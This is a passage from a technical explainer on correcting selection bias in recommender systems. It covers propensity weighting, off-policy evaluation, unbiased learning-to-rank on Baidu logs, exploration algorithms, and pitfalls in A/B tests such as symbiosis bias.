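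(90/0.9 + 8/0.1)/1,000 = (100 + 80)/1,000 = 0.18,

which is the true average. Statisticians call this inverse propensity scoring, or IPS. The naive calculation is the same formula with the wrong propensities. Using the overall rate of 260/1,000, or 0.26, for everybody gives 98/0.26/1,000, which is 0.377 again.

The method works for any pattern of propensities, provided that none is zero. Let Yᵢ be 1 if user *i* would watch the special after seeing it on screen, and 0 if not. Let Oᵢ be 1 if the system actually shows it to that user, which happens with probability pᵢ. For N users, the estimate is

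(1/N) · Σ OᵢYᵢ/pᵢ.

If the service made its random choices again and again, only Oᵢ would vary, and its average would be pᵢ. Each term would therefore average pᵢYᵢ/pᵢ = Yᵢ, and the whole estimate would average (1/N) · Σ Yᵢ, the true watch rate. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased. Unbiasedness does not limit how far the estimate from a single log may be from the truth.

The derivation also requires pᵢ to be that particular user's chance of being shown the item, or at least the chance for a group in which who sees the item is unrelated to how they would respond. Suppose the service shows the special to the keenest 90 per cent of fans. All 100 fans who would watch now see it, and dividing by 0.9 gives an estimate of 111. The propensity of 0.9 is correct for fans as a group, but the estimate is too high because the service no longer chooses among them at random.

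Survey statisticians used this kind of weighting long before recommenders existed. Schnabel and colleagues applied it to predicting ratings and introduced the phrase "recommendations as treatments", which Joachims and colleagues later used as the title of their overview. Comparing recommendations to medical treatments let Schnabel and colleagues borrow methods for studying patients who weren't randomly assigned to treatments. Others had already made this connection for bandits.

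In their film experiment, where they had set the propensities themselves, IPS estimated average errors of 0.102 and 0.026 for the two systems, the same as the true values. They then tried the method on two real datasets in which people had also rated randomly chosen items, which makes a fair test possible. In the first, from Yahoo's music service, 15,400 users had rated songs of their own choice, and 5,400 of them had also rated ten random songs each. In the second, 290 people recruited online looked for a coat in a web shop with 300 coats, then each rated 24 coats they had explored and 16 random ones.

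| Mean squared error on random items | Standard method | Same method with propensity weights |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo songs | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coats | 1.202 | 1.093 |

The gain for songs is large, but the weights depended on random ratings. Schnabel and colleagues had to set aside 5 per cent of those ratings to estimate how likely people were to rate a song they disliked. For coats, they used no random sample and estimated the propensities from facts such as the shopper's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat. The improvement was much smaller, but two data sets are too few to show whether the random sample caused the difference.

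### Small, zero and wrong propensities

IPS becomes unreliable when some propensities are very small. Suppose the service shows the comedian's special to non-fans with a propensity of 0.01 instead of 0.1. About eight of the 800 see it, and each watch among them now counts 100 times. The estimate is 0.10 if none of them watches, 0.20 if one does and 0.30 if two do. If exactly eight non-fans see the special, there is a 43 per cent chance that none watches and a 38 per cent chance that one does. The estimate is still right on average, but its standard deviation has grown from about 0.03 to about 0.09, half the true value.

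If the propensity for non-fans is zero, the log contains only fans' responses, and no calculation can recover the non-fans' watch rate. That rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the true average could lie anywhere between 0.10 and 0.90. A feed that always shows the highest-scoring items gives most items a propensity of zero for most users.

Joachims and colleagues describe several ways to make the estimate steadier. One is clipping, which sets a minimum propensity, or equivalently a maximum weight. With a minimum of 0.05, each watch by a non-fan counts 20 times instead of 100. The estimate then averages 0.116, which is clearly too low, but it varies so much less that its typical (root-mean-square) error falls from 0.09 to 0.07.

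The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights in the log instead of by the number of users. If the system happens to show the special to twice as many non-fans as expected, the sum of the weights also rises, which offsets much of the excess. The estimate is a weighted average of zeros and ones, so unlike the plain estimate, it cannot exceed 1. It has a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

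The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction qᵢ for every user and applies the weights only to the model's mistakes:

(1/N) · Σ [qᵢ + Oᵢ(Yᵢ − qᵢ)/pᵢ].

If the predictions are good, their errors are small and so are the corrections. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right. It can be biased when both are wrong. If engineers clip the weights to reduce its variance further, errors in the predictions can bias it even if the original propensities were right.

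The table compares the methods on three logs that the service might collect when non-fans have a propensity of 0.01. In each log, 180 fans are shown the special and 90 of them watch it. The model used in the doubly robust estimate correctly predicts a watch rate of 0.5 for fans, but its prediction of 0.08 for non-fans is slightly too low.

| Non-fans in the log | IPS | Clipped at 0.05 | Self-normalised | Doubly robust |
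|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 saw it, none watched | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 saw it, 2 watched | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 4 saw it, 1 watched | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The true value is 0.18 in every row, and no method comes closest to it in all of them. In the first row, all the methods are off by the same amount because eight people are too few to represent 800. If the propensity were zero, the doubly robust formula would return the model's prediction for the non-fans, and the log would contain no data to confirm or correct it.

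The propensities may also be wrong. Suppose non-fans have a propensity of 0.1 but the engineers believe it is 0.2. The estimate falls to 0.14, an error of 0.04. If they believe it is 0.05, the estimate rises to 0.26, an error of 0.08. Guessing too high is therefore safer than guessing too low by the same factor, and Schnabel and colleagues note that deliberately overestimating small propensities can help because it also reduces the variance. In their simulations, even badly estimated propensities never did worse than the naive average, though in all of these tests the estimation method could represent the rule that determined which ratings were missing.

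### Judging and training a new recommender on an old log

Engineers use the same weights to ask how a new recommender would have performed if it had been running while the old one collected the log. This is called off-policy evaluation, or offline A/B testing, and it is attractive because a live test takes days or weeks and may give people worse recommendations in the meantime. Each logged response *r* gets the weight

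π(a | x)/π₀(a | x),

where π₀ is the probability that the old system chose item *a* in situation *x*, and π is the probability that the new one would.

In the superhero example, if a new system always picked *Midsommar*, the *Midsommar* impressions would have a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and the superhero impressions a weight of zero. The estimated watch rate is 40 × 10/1,000, or 0.40. For a system that chose between the films by coin toss, the estimate is (180 × 0.5/0.9 + 40 × 0.5/0.1)/1,000, or 0.30. Both estimates are correct, although neither system has ever run. An engineer can also use these estimates to train a system, by searching for the one with the highest estimate.

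YouTube was an early industrial user of this kind of training. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) first used a simulation to show why the correction might be necessary. They gave ten items rewards from 1 to 10 and used a logging policy that favoured the low-reward items, choosing item 1 ten times as often as item 10. A system trained on this log without correction ended up choosing each item in proportion to its reward times its frequency in the log. It chose items 5 and 6 most often and item 10 less than 5 per cent of the time. Its average reward is 5.5, compared with 4 for the logging policy. With the correction, the system learned to choose item 10 every time.

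Unlike in the simulation, Chen and colleagues could not record propensities on YouTube, because many recommenders contributed to its log, some belonged to other teams, and some always made the same choice in the same situation. They instead trained an additional part of their neural network to predict which video the mixture of recommenders would choose for a given user, and used its probabilities as propensities. If one recommender always picks video A for a certain kind of user and another always picks video B, the mixture looks much like a random choice between them. This approximation is not good enough if the recommenders divided users between A and B using information that the added part of the network did not have.

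They also accepted some bias on purpose by capping the weights at about 20 and correcting only for the choice of the current video. They ignored how a different recommender's earlier choices would have changed the user's situation by that point.

In a live test, the correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions that came from outside the most frequently suggested videos. Viewing time did not change significantly, but users watched 0.53 per cent more videos. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that people enjoyed the service more, but the evidence is weak. Watching more videos in the same total time means spending less time on each, and some of the extra videos may have disappointed users.

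A second version accounted for YouTube recommending many videos at once. The standard correction tends to put nearly all the probability on the single best video, whereas the modified one stops raising a video's probability once it is likely to make the page, which leaves room for others. This version raised viewing time by 0.85 per cent and slightly reduced the number of videos watched. When the team later raised the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 150, viewing time fell by 0.52 per cent, so in this case removing some of the bias made the recommender worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against adding these percentages together, since each improvement became the baseline for the next test.

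*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on this design. It also estimates the logging policy, but it corrects for a sequence of recommendations by multiplying their weights together. This deals with part of what YouTube's version ignored, but it also makes extreme weights more likely, since five steps with a weight of 3 each give a combined weight of 243.

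### Tests on Baidu's search logs

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) applied propensity weights to position bias, using the chance that a user examines a result as the propensity. Many similar methods followed, and researchers tested most of them on simulated clicks. They usually take documents that experts have rated and generate clicks from a formula such as P(examined) × P(relevant). They then check whether the method can undo the bias, and a method built on the same formula naturally does well.

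*A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Zou et al., 2022) made a harder test possible by releasing logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The dataset contains more than 1.2 billion search sessions with real clicks. For evaluation, it also includes 7,008 queries whose results experts rated from 0 to 4. Zou and colleagues trained a language model on the clicks with each of four well-known corrections and without any correction. None of the four clearly improved on the uncorrected model.

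Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, found reasons to distrust that first result. They scored rankings by discounted cumulative gain, which adds up the experts' ratings of the top ten results and gives less weight to those ranked lower. A random order scored about 6.69, higher than every model in the original comparison. The original experiment had also used a ready-made estimate of position bias instead of one based on Baidu's data, and more than a fifth of the "documents" were placeholders without useful content.

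Hager and colleagues cleaned the data and ran the comparison again. They estimated the position bias in four ways, and all four showed that users pay far more attention to the top results. They then trained small ranking models on 1.8 million sessions using six corrections and three uncorrected methods, tuned each one, and repeated the training five times. The corrections improved ranking slightly or not at all, and some made it worse.

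They also trained six language models from scratch, each on 512 million documents. A "pointwise" model predicts clicks on each result separately, and a "listwise" model compares the results on a page with each other.

| Training method | Ranking score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Pointwise, no correction | 7.251 |
| Pointwise, separate network for position | 7.456 |
| Pointwise, propensity weights | 6.296 |
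| Listwise, no correction | 8.478 |
| Listwise, propensity weights | 7.450 |
| Listwise, joint estimate of position bias and relevance | 7.802 |

The best model used no correction, and propensity weights lowered the score in both groups. Comparing the results on a page with one another mattered more than any correction. Hager and colleagues also found that BM25, an old keyword-matching formula, ranked the experts' documents better than their click-trained models did.

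The corrections improved click prediction in the pointwise ranking models tested. This is a limited success, because a model that accounts for position can predict clicks better without being any better at identifying good documents.

The Baidu tests are the best available evidence on real search logs, but they do not settle whether the corrections work. Experts and users may disagree about what is relevant. The clicks came from the first ten results, while the experts also rated documents from much further down, and only 12.7 per cent of the rated queries appeared in the training data. User behaviour may also be more complicated than the position model assumes. Because their four estimates of position bias agreed, Hager and colleagues thought it unlikely that the bias was absent or impossible to estimate. But they suspected that Baidu's system had moved documents in response to circumstances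 not recorded in the data, which could have biased all four estimates in the same way. The results do show that success on simulated clicks poorly predicts success on real ones.

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) examines when the position model can be trusted. It studies the method in the second row of the table, which companies including Airbnb and YouTube have used in some form. One network estimates relevance and another estimates the effect of position. The system adds their outputs during training, but ranks by the relevance estimate alone. Other researchers had reported that the method gets worse as the ranking that produced the clicks gets better, which is a problem for any company that keeps improving its ranking.

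Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke proved that a better ranking does no harm by itself. The two networks can separate relevance from position if they can represent how users behave and if either documents change position or similar documents appear in different positions. When the networks can't represent users' behavior, the logging policy can make their errors worse. For example, a shop might use a rule that puts its own products first, based on information that the new model lacks. The model's errors then correlate with position, and it attributes some of the appeal of the shop's products to the top position.

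They confirmed this in simulations with data from Microsoft's search engine Bing. When the logging policy ranked by all 136 features of a document and the new model had only 100 of them, the model's estimates of position bias were wrong, especially when the policy varied its ranking least. Weighting each example by the inverse of the document's chance of appearing in the position where it was shown removed much of the additional error, but only if documents sometimes changed places at random. With a fixed ranking, the weights made no difference. They also found that part of the original puzzle was an artefact, because earlier studies had created "good" rankings by sorting documents by the experts' own ratings, which no model could fully predict from the features it had.

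*A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias* (2025) likewise swaps documents at random in its simulations, so that the same document appears in several positions. It then uses the Baidu logs as its real-world test.

### How ordinary engineering adds confounding

A confounder influences both what a person receives and how the person responds. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Champagne. People who drink more of it may live longer on average, but only because they are richer. Among people with the same income, the confounder in this example, Champagne may shorten life. Merkov and colleagues, who work at the advertising company Criteo, argue that recommenders ought to be free of this problem because a company has a record of all the information its software used to choose an item, whereas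 a doctor may choose a treatment for reasons that nobody writes down. They think companies reintroduce the problem by leaving some of that information out when they train the next model.

In the example of the comedian's special, suppose the system that collected the log used a feature for whether someone is a fan, and the engineers now drop it because it is expensive to maintain. They train a simpler model on the old log, and without the feature it estimates that 37.7 per cent of people watch the special when it appears. If a cookery show has a watch rate of 25 per cent for everyone, the new system will show everyone the special instead, and only 18 per cent will watch it. Nothing the engineers did looks like a mistake, because the same training procedure would have worked on a log from a system that had never used the fan feature.

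Merkov and colleagues simulated a sequence of this kind with 400,000 samples. A team starts with random recommendations, then bases them on one feature, then on two, and finally goes back to one. The click rate drops below its earlier level on the day after the team removes the second feature, because the model has learned from a log in which that feature still influenced the choices. The click rate recovers a day later, since the next log comes from the simpler system. A team that retrains daily on only the previous day's data can wait for the problem to pass.

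A/B tests can make this problem last. Companies often compare a simple system A with a richer system B by giving each to some of the users, but train both on the combined log to have more data. B keeps using the additional feature to choose items, so its share of the log keeps biasing A's training. In the simulation, A's click rate stayed low throughout the test. The test would therefore overstate the benefit of the additional feature, because it compares B with a version of A that B's data has made worse. Training each system only on its own users' responses prevents this but leaves both with less data.

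Dividing the work among teams can have the same effect. An online shop might multiply one model's probability of a click by another model's probability of a sale after a click. Sales are much rarer than clicks, so sound statistical practice suggests giving the sales model fewer features. But the features that only the click model uses still influence which products people see, and they may also influence who buys. If so, they are confounders missing from the sales model. The click model can have the same problem with features that only the sales model uses. A similar problem arises when one team decides whether to show a recommendation and another decides which one.

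The remedy that Merkov and colleagues propose is to train on every feature that influenced the logged choices, even if the final system must do without some of them. In the comedian's case the engineers would estimate the watch rate separately for fans and others, then average the two according to their shares of all users:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

One suggestion for systems made of several parts is to fit a complete model first and then use it to find the best simple rules for each part. Propensity weights can also correct the estimate, since weighting with propensities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.18 as well. But the propensities must come from the system that made the choices. An engineer who estimated them from the log without the fan feature would find a propensity of 0.26 for everyone and get 0.377 again. YouTube's estimated propensities carry the same risk if another recommender used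 information that the network lacked.

The argument is logically sound, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to check it. It is less clear how much damage the problem does in practice. Merkov and colleagues rely on simulations with two features and ten possible recommendations, and they give no measurements from Criteo or any other live system to support the word "pervasive" in their title. A model with hundreds of overlapping features may lose little when one disappears, because it can still use the others to identify the fans.

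## Random exposure and controlled experiments

Every correction for selection bias needs some chance variation in what the system shows, and a company can create that variation on purpose. Suppose a video service tosses a coin for each of 20,000 users and puts the cookery video on the home screens of those who get heads. Of the 10,000 people who see it there, 2,000 watch it. Of the 10,000 who don't, 500 find it themselves and watch it. The coin tosses don't depend on anyone's tastes, so each group should contain about the same proportion of keen cooks. The first group's watch rate, 0.20, estimates the average of Y(shown) for all 20,000 people, and the second group's rate, 0.05, estimates the average of Y(not shown). The difference, 0.15, estimates the average uplift.

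Even when a coin toss decides who sees a recommendation, we can't tell what any one viewer would have done otherwise, or how many people the recommendation influenced. If 20 per cent of viewers watch with the recommendation and 5 per cent watch without it, the recommendation may have prompted 15 per cent to watch and put nobody off, or prompted 20 per cent and put off another 5 per cent who would otherwise have watched. A larger experiment would not distinguish these possibilities.

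### Epsilon-greedy choice and Thompson sampling

A service with millions of items can't run a separate coin-toss experiment on each. Exploration algorithms instead mix some chance into everyday recommending. The simplest is epsilon-greedy choice, where epsilon (ε) is a small probability that the engineers set:

1. The system keeps an estimate of each item's response rate.
2. Before each impression, it draws a random number between 0 and 1.
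3. If the number is above ε, the system shows the item with the highest estimate. Otherwise it picks one of the K available items at random.
4. It logs the response and updates that item's estimate.

The top item has a propensity of 1 − ε + ε/K, and every other item has a propensity of ε/K. The engineers know every propensity exactly, and none is zero. In the earlier example of two new videos, the second never got an impression because the model underestimated it. With ε = 0.1, it would get about 500 of every 10,000 impressions and about 25 likes from them, which would raise the model's estimate of its like rate from 4 per cent towards the true 5 per cent.

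Epsilon-greedy choice wastes impressions, because it tries a video that 10,000 people have ignored as often as one that nobody has seen. Thompson sampling explores in proportion to its uncertainty:

1. For each item, the system keeps a probability distribution over possible response rates. It might begin by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
2. Before each impression, it draws one rate at random from each item's distribution.
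3. It shows the item with the highest draw.
4. It updates that item's distribution with the response.

An item with *s* responses and *f* non-responses has a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. Suppose video A has 50 likes from 1,000 impressions, and video B has none from 20. A's distribution has a narrow peak near 5 per cent. B's is wide, since a video that 8 per cent of people like could easily get no likes in 20 impressions. B's draw is higher than A's about one time in three, so B gets about a third of the next impressions. If B still has no likes after 100 impressions, its draw exceeds A's less than one time in 100, so the system rarely shows it.

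### The cost of random exposure

A service with many items needs a large number of random impressions to estimate how users respond to each one. If it has 10,000 items and makes 1 per cent of a million impressions random, each item gets an average of one random impression. That is far too few to estimate a response rate of 5 per cent. To estimate that rate with a standard error of one percentage point, the service needs 0.05 × 0.95/0.01² = 475 random impressions per item. With 1 per cent of impressions still random, it would have to serve 475 million in total, and it would then know only each item's average appeal across all users, not who likes it.

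Random impressions also give users worse recommendations. If users respond to 8 per cent of the system's own choices and 2 per cent of random items, 10,000 random impressions lose about 600 of the 80,000 responses the system would otherwise get.

Few companies have published random-exposure data. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest collection that identifies individual users, which comes from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. For two weeks in 2022, whenever the app recommended a list of videos to a selected user, it had a fixed probability of replacing one video with a random choice from a pool of 7,583. The company has kept that probability secret. Users did not know about the experiment. The app recorded twelve kinds of response, including likes, viewing time and "hate".

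Gao and colleagues compare their data with earlier collections, and dividing impressions or ratings by items shows how thinly each one is spread:

| Dataset | Random impressions or ratings | Items | Average per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coats | 4,640 | 300 | 15 |
| Yahoo songs | 54,000 | 1,000 | 54 |
| KuaiRand | 1,186,059 | 7,583 | 156 |
| Open Bandit | 2,691,861 | 80 | 33,648 |
| Yahoo news (first version) | 45,811,883 | 271 | 169,048 |

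The last two have plenty of data per item, but they cover few items and do not identify users, so researchers can't use them to study how a system learns one person's tastes. KuaiRand can support such research, but its random impressions cover less than 1 per cent of the possible pairs of user and video. The random videos also came from a pool far smaller than the 32 million videos that the same users received through ordinary recommendations. The users were not quite a random sample, because the researchers started with more than 200,000 people and kept the 27,285 who had received at least ten random videos, which favours heavy users of the app.

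### Google's tests of exploration

Exploration makes recommendations worse at first, and its benefits may come much later and to other people. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains why ordinary tests of it often find no effect or a loss. Users in the exploration group see more unpromising videos, but when one of those videos turns out to be good, the system recommends it to everyone, including the comparison group.

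The Google team therefore divided both the users and the videos of a large short-video platform into groups. Users could receive only their own group's videos, and all of a creator's videos went into the same group. The team also kept the proportions equal, so 5 per cent of users explored 5 per cent of the videos. If 5 per cent of users had explored the whole collection, they would hardly have changed it.

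The comparison group had the usual recommender, and the other group had the same recommender with some places reserved for new and little-seen videos. After a certain number of positive responses, a video could no longer appear in these places, and the team counted only the responses it received after that.

| Later positive responses | Period | Increase in the number of videos reaching this level |
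|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

Exploration thus found videos that later became very popular without further help. In a separate four-week test of whether users benefit from a larger choice, the team randomly hid part of the collection from some users. Fewer people had satisfying sessions each day, as measured by a model that predicts survey answers. The drop grew as the weeks went by and was roughly proportional to the loss of videos that could find an audience.

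Su and colleagues conclude that exploration satisfies users in the long run because it gives them more to choose from. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because hiding a random part of the collection, as they did, removes established favourites, whereas exploration adds new items. They also warn that the benefit may level off as the collection grows.

They also tested a form of Thompson sampling inside the ranker. A neural network predicts whether a user will finish a video, and its last layer describes each pairing of user and video by a list of 128 numbers, φ. From the lists in its training examples, the system builds a matrix Σ and calculates the uncertainty of a new prediction as

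variance = σ²·φᵀΣ⁻¹φ,

where σ² is a constant that the engineers choose. The variance is large when few past examples resemble the new pairing. The system then draws a score for each candidate from a normal distribution with this variance, centred on the network's prediction, and ranks the candidates by their draws.

In a six-week test with 0.3 per cent of traffic in each group, positive responses to recent videos rose by 1.2 to 2.6 per cent, depending on the videos' age. Users responded positively to 1.25 per cent more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. Both groups had access to the same videos, so a larger collection can't explain the difference. Su and colleagues suggest that people discovered new interests and that users of short videos like fresh material.

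### An A/B test of two rankers

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns each user to one of two systems and compares the groups' average results. For example, half the users might get ranker A, the current one, for two weeks, while the other half get ranker B, which gives replies a lower weight. The engineers don't need to know any item's propensity, because they are comparing whole rankers.

Suppose 5.0 per cent of users follow a new account during a test under A, and the company wants to detect a rise to 5.5 per cent. With *n* users in each arm, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95/n). Engineers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5 per cent of the time, which means a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. They also want an 80 per cent chance, known as 80 per cent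 power, of getting a significant result if the rise is real. This requires a true difference about 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 in total. Solving for *n* gives a common rule of thumb:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p)/d² = 16 × 0.05 × 0.95/0.005² ≈ 30,000 users per arm,

where *p* is the starting rate and *d* is the difference to detect. The 16 is 2 × 2.8², rounded up.

Because *d* is squared, detecting a rise a tenth as large, from 5.0 to 5.05 per cent, takes a hundred times as many people, or about three million per arm. Mature platforms often look for effects of this size. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a Pinterest test from April to June 2025 with about 12 million users per arm. The new model considered whether people return to items they have saved, and it raised clicks on revisited items by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent.

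### When two rankers learn from the same log

An A/B test assumes that each user's result depends only on the ranker that user gets. Rankers usually break this assumption because they train on a shared log, so each ranker's performance depends partly on data from the other. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias".

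A company can choose the wrong ranker if it tests two rankers that learn from the same log. Suppose 8 per cent of people like one new video and 5 per cent like another, but the first estimates favour the second. With its own log, a greedy ranker, which never explores, keeps showing the second video and gets a 5 per cent like rate. An epsilon-greedy ranker with ε = 0.1 soon finds the better video and shows it 95 per cent of the time, for a like rate of 7.85 per cent. If the two share a log, the greedy ranker learns about the better video from the other's exploration and then shows it every time, for a like rate of 8 per cent. The greedy ranker therefore scores higher in the test, but if the company gave it to everyone, it would lose the data from exploration and do much worse on the next pair of new videos.

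Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that a test can quite generally pick the wrong winner when the algorithms it compares share data. They measure performance by regret, the total reward an algorithm loses by not always choosing the best option. When the greedy algorithm runs alone, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, since it can get permanently stuck on a worse option. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores well, its regret stops growing, while its competitor's still rises slowly because exploring means giving up some reward. The test therefore favors the greedy algorithm, even though it would do worse than its competitor if each ran alone.

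Sharing data does not reverse the result if the worse algorithm explores too much. For example, a ranker that picks half its items at random will get fewer responses no matter what data it has.

Li and colleagues suggest a check that uses the gradual rollouts companies often run, in which a new ranker goes to 1 per cent of users, then 10, then 50. If the new ranker looks better than the old one but the average result for all users gets worse as its share grows, it has probably been benefiting from data produced by the old ranker's exploration. The check takes little extra work, but the theory behind it comes from simple bandit problems, not feeds with millions of changing items.

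Evidence from a live system is more limited. Brennan and colleagues analysed a Google test that recommended more recently published items in a quarter of countries. Users in the other countries with the most similar tastes also began to view more recent items, as would be expected if data from the treated countries had influenced recommendations elsewhere. However, the analysis compares countries before and during the test, and the researchers say it isn't rigorous proof.

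Companies can separate the two rankers in several ways, each with a cost:

| Design | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Gives similar users, such as those in one country, the same ranker | Less precise results, and some data still crosses between clusters |
| Separate logs | Trains each ranker only on its own users' responses | Each ranker has less data, which may hurt one more than the other |
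| Separate users and items | Also gives each ranker its own share of the items | Less data and fewer items to recommend |
| Switchback | Gives everyone one ranker, then the other, in turn | Earlier recommendations affect later behaviour, and demand changes over time |

Brennan and colleagues give a simple model of separate logs and clustering. Let W be the total influence of other users' data on one user's result, and let γ₀ and γ₁ be the usefulness of the data that the old and new rankers collect. If both rankers benefit equally from the same data, an ordinary test with equal groups overstates the new ranker's advantage by about W(γ₀ − γ₁). Separate logs only halve this error, because each ranker still has half the data it would have after a full launch. Clustering leaves only the part of W that crosses cluster boundaries. If 80 per cent of the influence comes from within a user's own cluster,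 clustering cuts the error by 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for separate logs.

In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, all three designs reduced the error. Separating both users and items reduced it most in the main comparison, and clustering reduced it least. In the worst cases, the ordinary test made an algorithm's response rate look almost ten times as high as it was. The ranking changed with how much the simulated users trusted recommendations, so a company can't assume that the design that did best here will do best on its own platform.

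### Creators, slow effects and the choice of measure

Recommendations also affect people other than the users who receive them. If a user sends a recommended video to a friend in the other test group, both groups respond to it. Creators may also change what they make. In Google's exploration test, the gap between the groups widened over time because creators in the exploring group produced more videos that found an audience. A test that divided only the users could not have measured this, since creators' new videos would have gone to both groups.

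Tests on creators can also overstate the effect of a change. Suppose a platform boosts the new videos of 1 per cent of its creators, and these videos rise from thirtieth place to tenth. If it boosted every new video, most would rise much less because they would compete with one another for the same places. Li and colleagues describe a solution from earlier research, in which the platform works out where the treated videos would rank if all new videos were boosted, and places them there during the test.

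How long researchers follow users also matters. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) followed users of a Chinese short-video platform for eight weeks after an experiment ended. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded videos urging viewers to go to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once one of the videos had appeared. In a sample of 200,000 people, 18.5 per cent of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group.

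The treated group then spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app at night and 2.18 per cent more overall. In the eighth week after the campaign, their night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher. A test that ended with the campaign would have shown the initial increase but not how long it lasted.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders acted as "forced exploration", revealing an interest in celebrity entertainment that the recommender had missed and then learned to serve. Random assignment makes it credible that the boost increased use, but it does not show why. Over the following eight weeks, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.58 per cent of its former level, while the share for games rose by 3.89 per cent. Some people may instead have got into the habit of staying up, and may watch different things at night.

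A company can look for slow effects with a holdout, a small random group that keeps the old system for months after everyone else has changed. It can also look for an early signal that predicts whether people will return. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) points out that return visits are sparse, delayed and hard to attribute to any one recommendation. It also finds that clicks on Pins, the items on Pinterest, were associated with more return visits under one way of standardising the data, but with fewer once the analysis allowed for the number of impressions. Saves were associated with more return visits under both. These are associations, so the signals still need testing in live experiments.

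A long, well-designed test can still measure the wrong thing. The survey *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) notes that a rise in click rates often overstates a recommender's value, and mentions algorithms that increased interest in apps without leading to downloads. Testing on more users would make the estimate of clicks more precise, but clicks could still overstate the recommender's value to the company.

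### Detecting feedback with added noise

An A/B test compares systems that engineers have chosen, but large companies also have models that feed into one another in ways nobody fully understands. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2014), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, imagine a search engine with a model that predicts whether a result is news. The model has learned that news gets many clicks. If the search engine features the results that the model rates as likely news, they get more clicks, and the model then rates them as even more likely to be news.

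To detect such loops, Wager and colleagues define feedback as a difference between two potential outcomes: the model's next prediction after its current one goes live, minus the next prediction if it had never gone live. Only one of these ever exists for a given case. Their solution is to add a small random number ν to each live prediction and see whether the next prediction moves with it. Nothing else in the world depends on ν, so any systematic relationship must come from feedback. In the simplest case, the strength of the feedback is the slope

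β = Cov(next prediction, ν)/Var(ν).

If raising a score by 0.1 makes the next score 0.03 higher on average, β is 0.3. The noise can be small if there are enough cases. When predictions naturally vary with a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of β is 10/√n, or about 0.03 with 100,000 cases. Controlling for each case's current prediction removes much of the natural variation and makes the estimate more precise. A more flexible version of the method can detect nonlinear feedback, such as a sudden jump when a score crosses zero and the search engine starts to feature a result.

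The published trial was a simulation rather than a live test. The team took about 100,000 historical cases from a search system, used half to fit the model, and simulated feedback in the other half with about six invented rules. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the rules did not match the method's assumptions.

The method measures how each case's noise affects the next prediction for that same case. In a recommender, if responses to one video change a shared model and so alter the scores of thousands of others, the slope will not capture most of that feedback. The method also doesn't show whether the feedback is harmful, since a system that correctly learns from a successful recommendation has feedback too.

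### Identifying a prediction's effect from a log

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when a company could learn the effect of its predictions from existing records. They want to know the average outcome for people with features *x* if the system gave them a prediction ŷ of the company's choosing, which they write as

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

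The "do" means that someone sets the prediction, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. The records must include the predictions, which public datasets rarely contain.

Even then, the effect is generally impossible to recover if the system always gives the same prediction to people with the same features. Suppose it always predicts ŷ = 2x, and the outcomes follow y = 5x. The records fit y = 5x + 0·ŷ, in which predictions have no effect, exactly as well as y = x + 2ŷ, in which they have a large one, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish the two.

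Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect can be recovered under any of three conditions:

- **Random predictions.** If people with the same features sometimes get different predictions, their outcomes can be compared directly. When a prediction works only through a later decision, such as whether to show an item, randomness in that decision is enough. Exploration in a feed provides this.
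- **A prediction rule more complex than the direct relationship.** Suppose the system predicts ŷ = x² and the outcomes follow y = 3x + 2x². If the features' direct effect is known to be a straight line, the curved part must come from the prediction, whose effect is therefore 2.
- **Predictions in separate categories.** If a bank labels everyone above a certain score "high risk", people just above and just below it are nearly alike but get different labels. A jump in their outcomes at that score reveals the label's effect.

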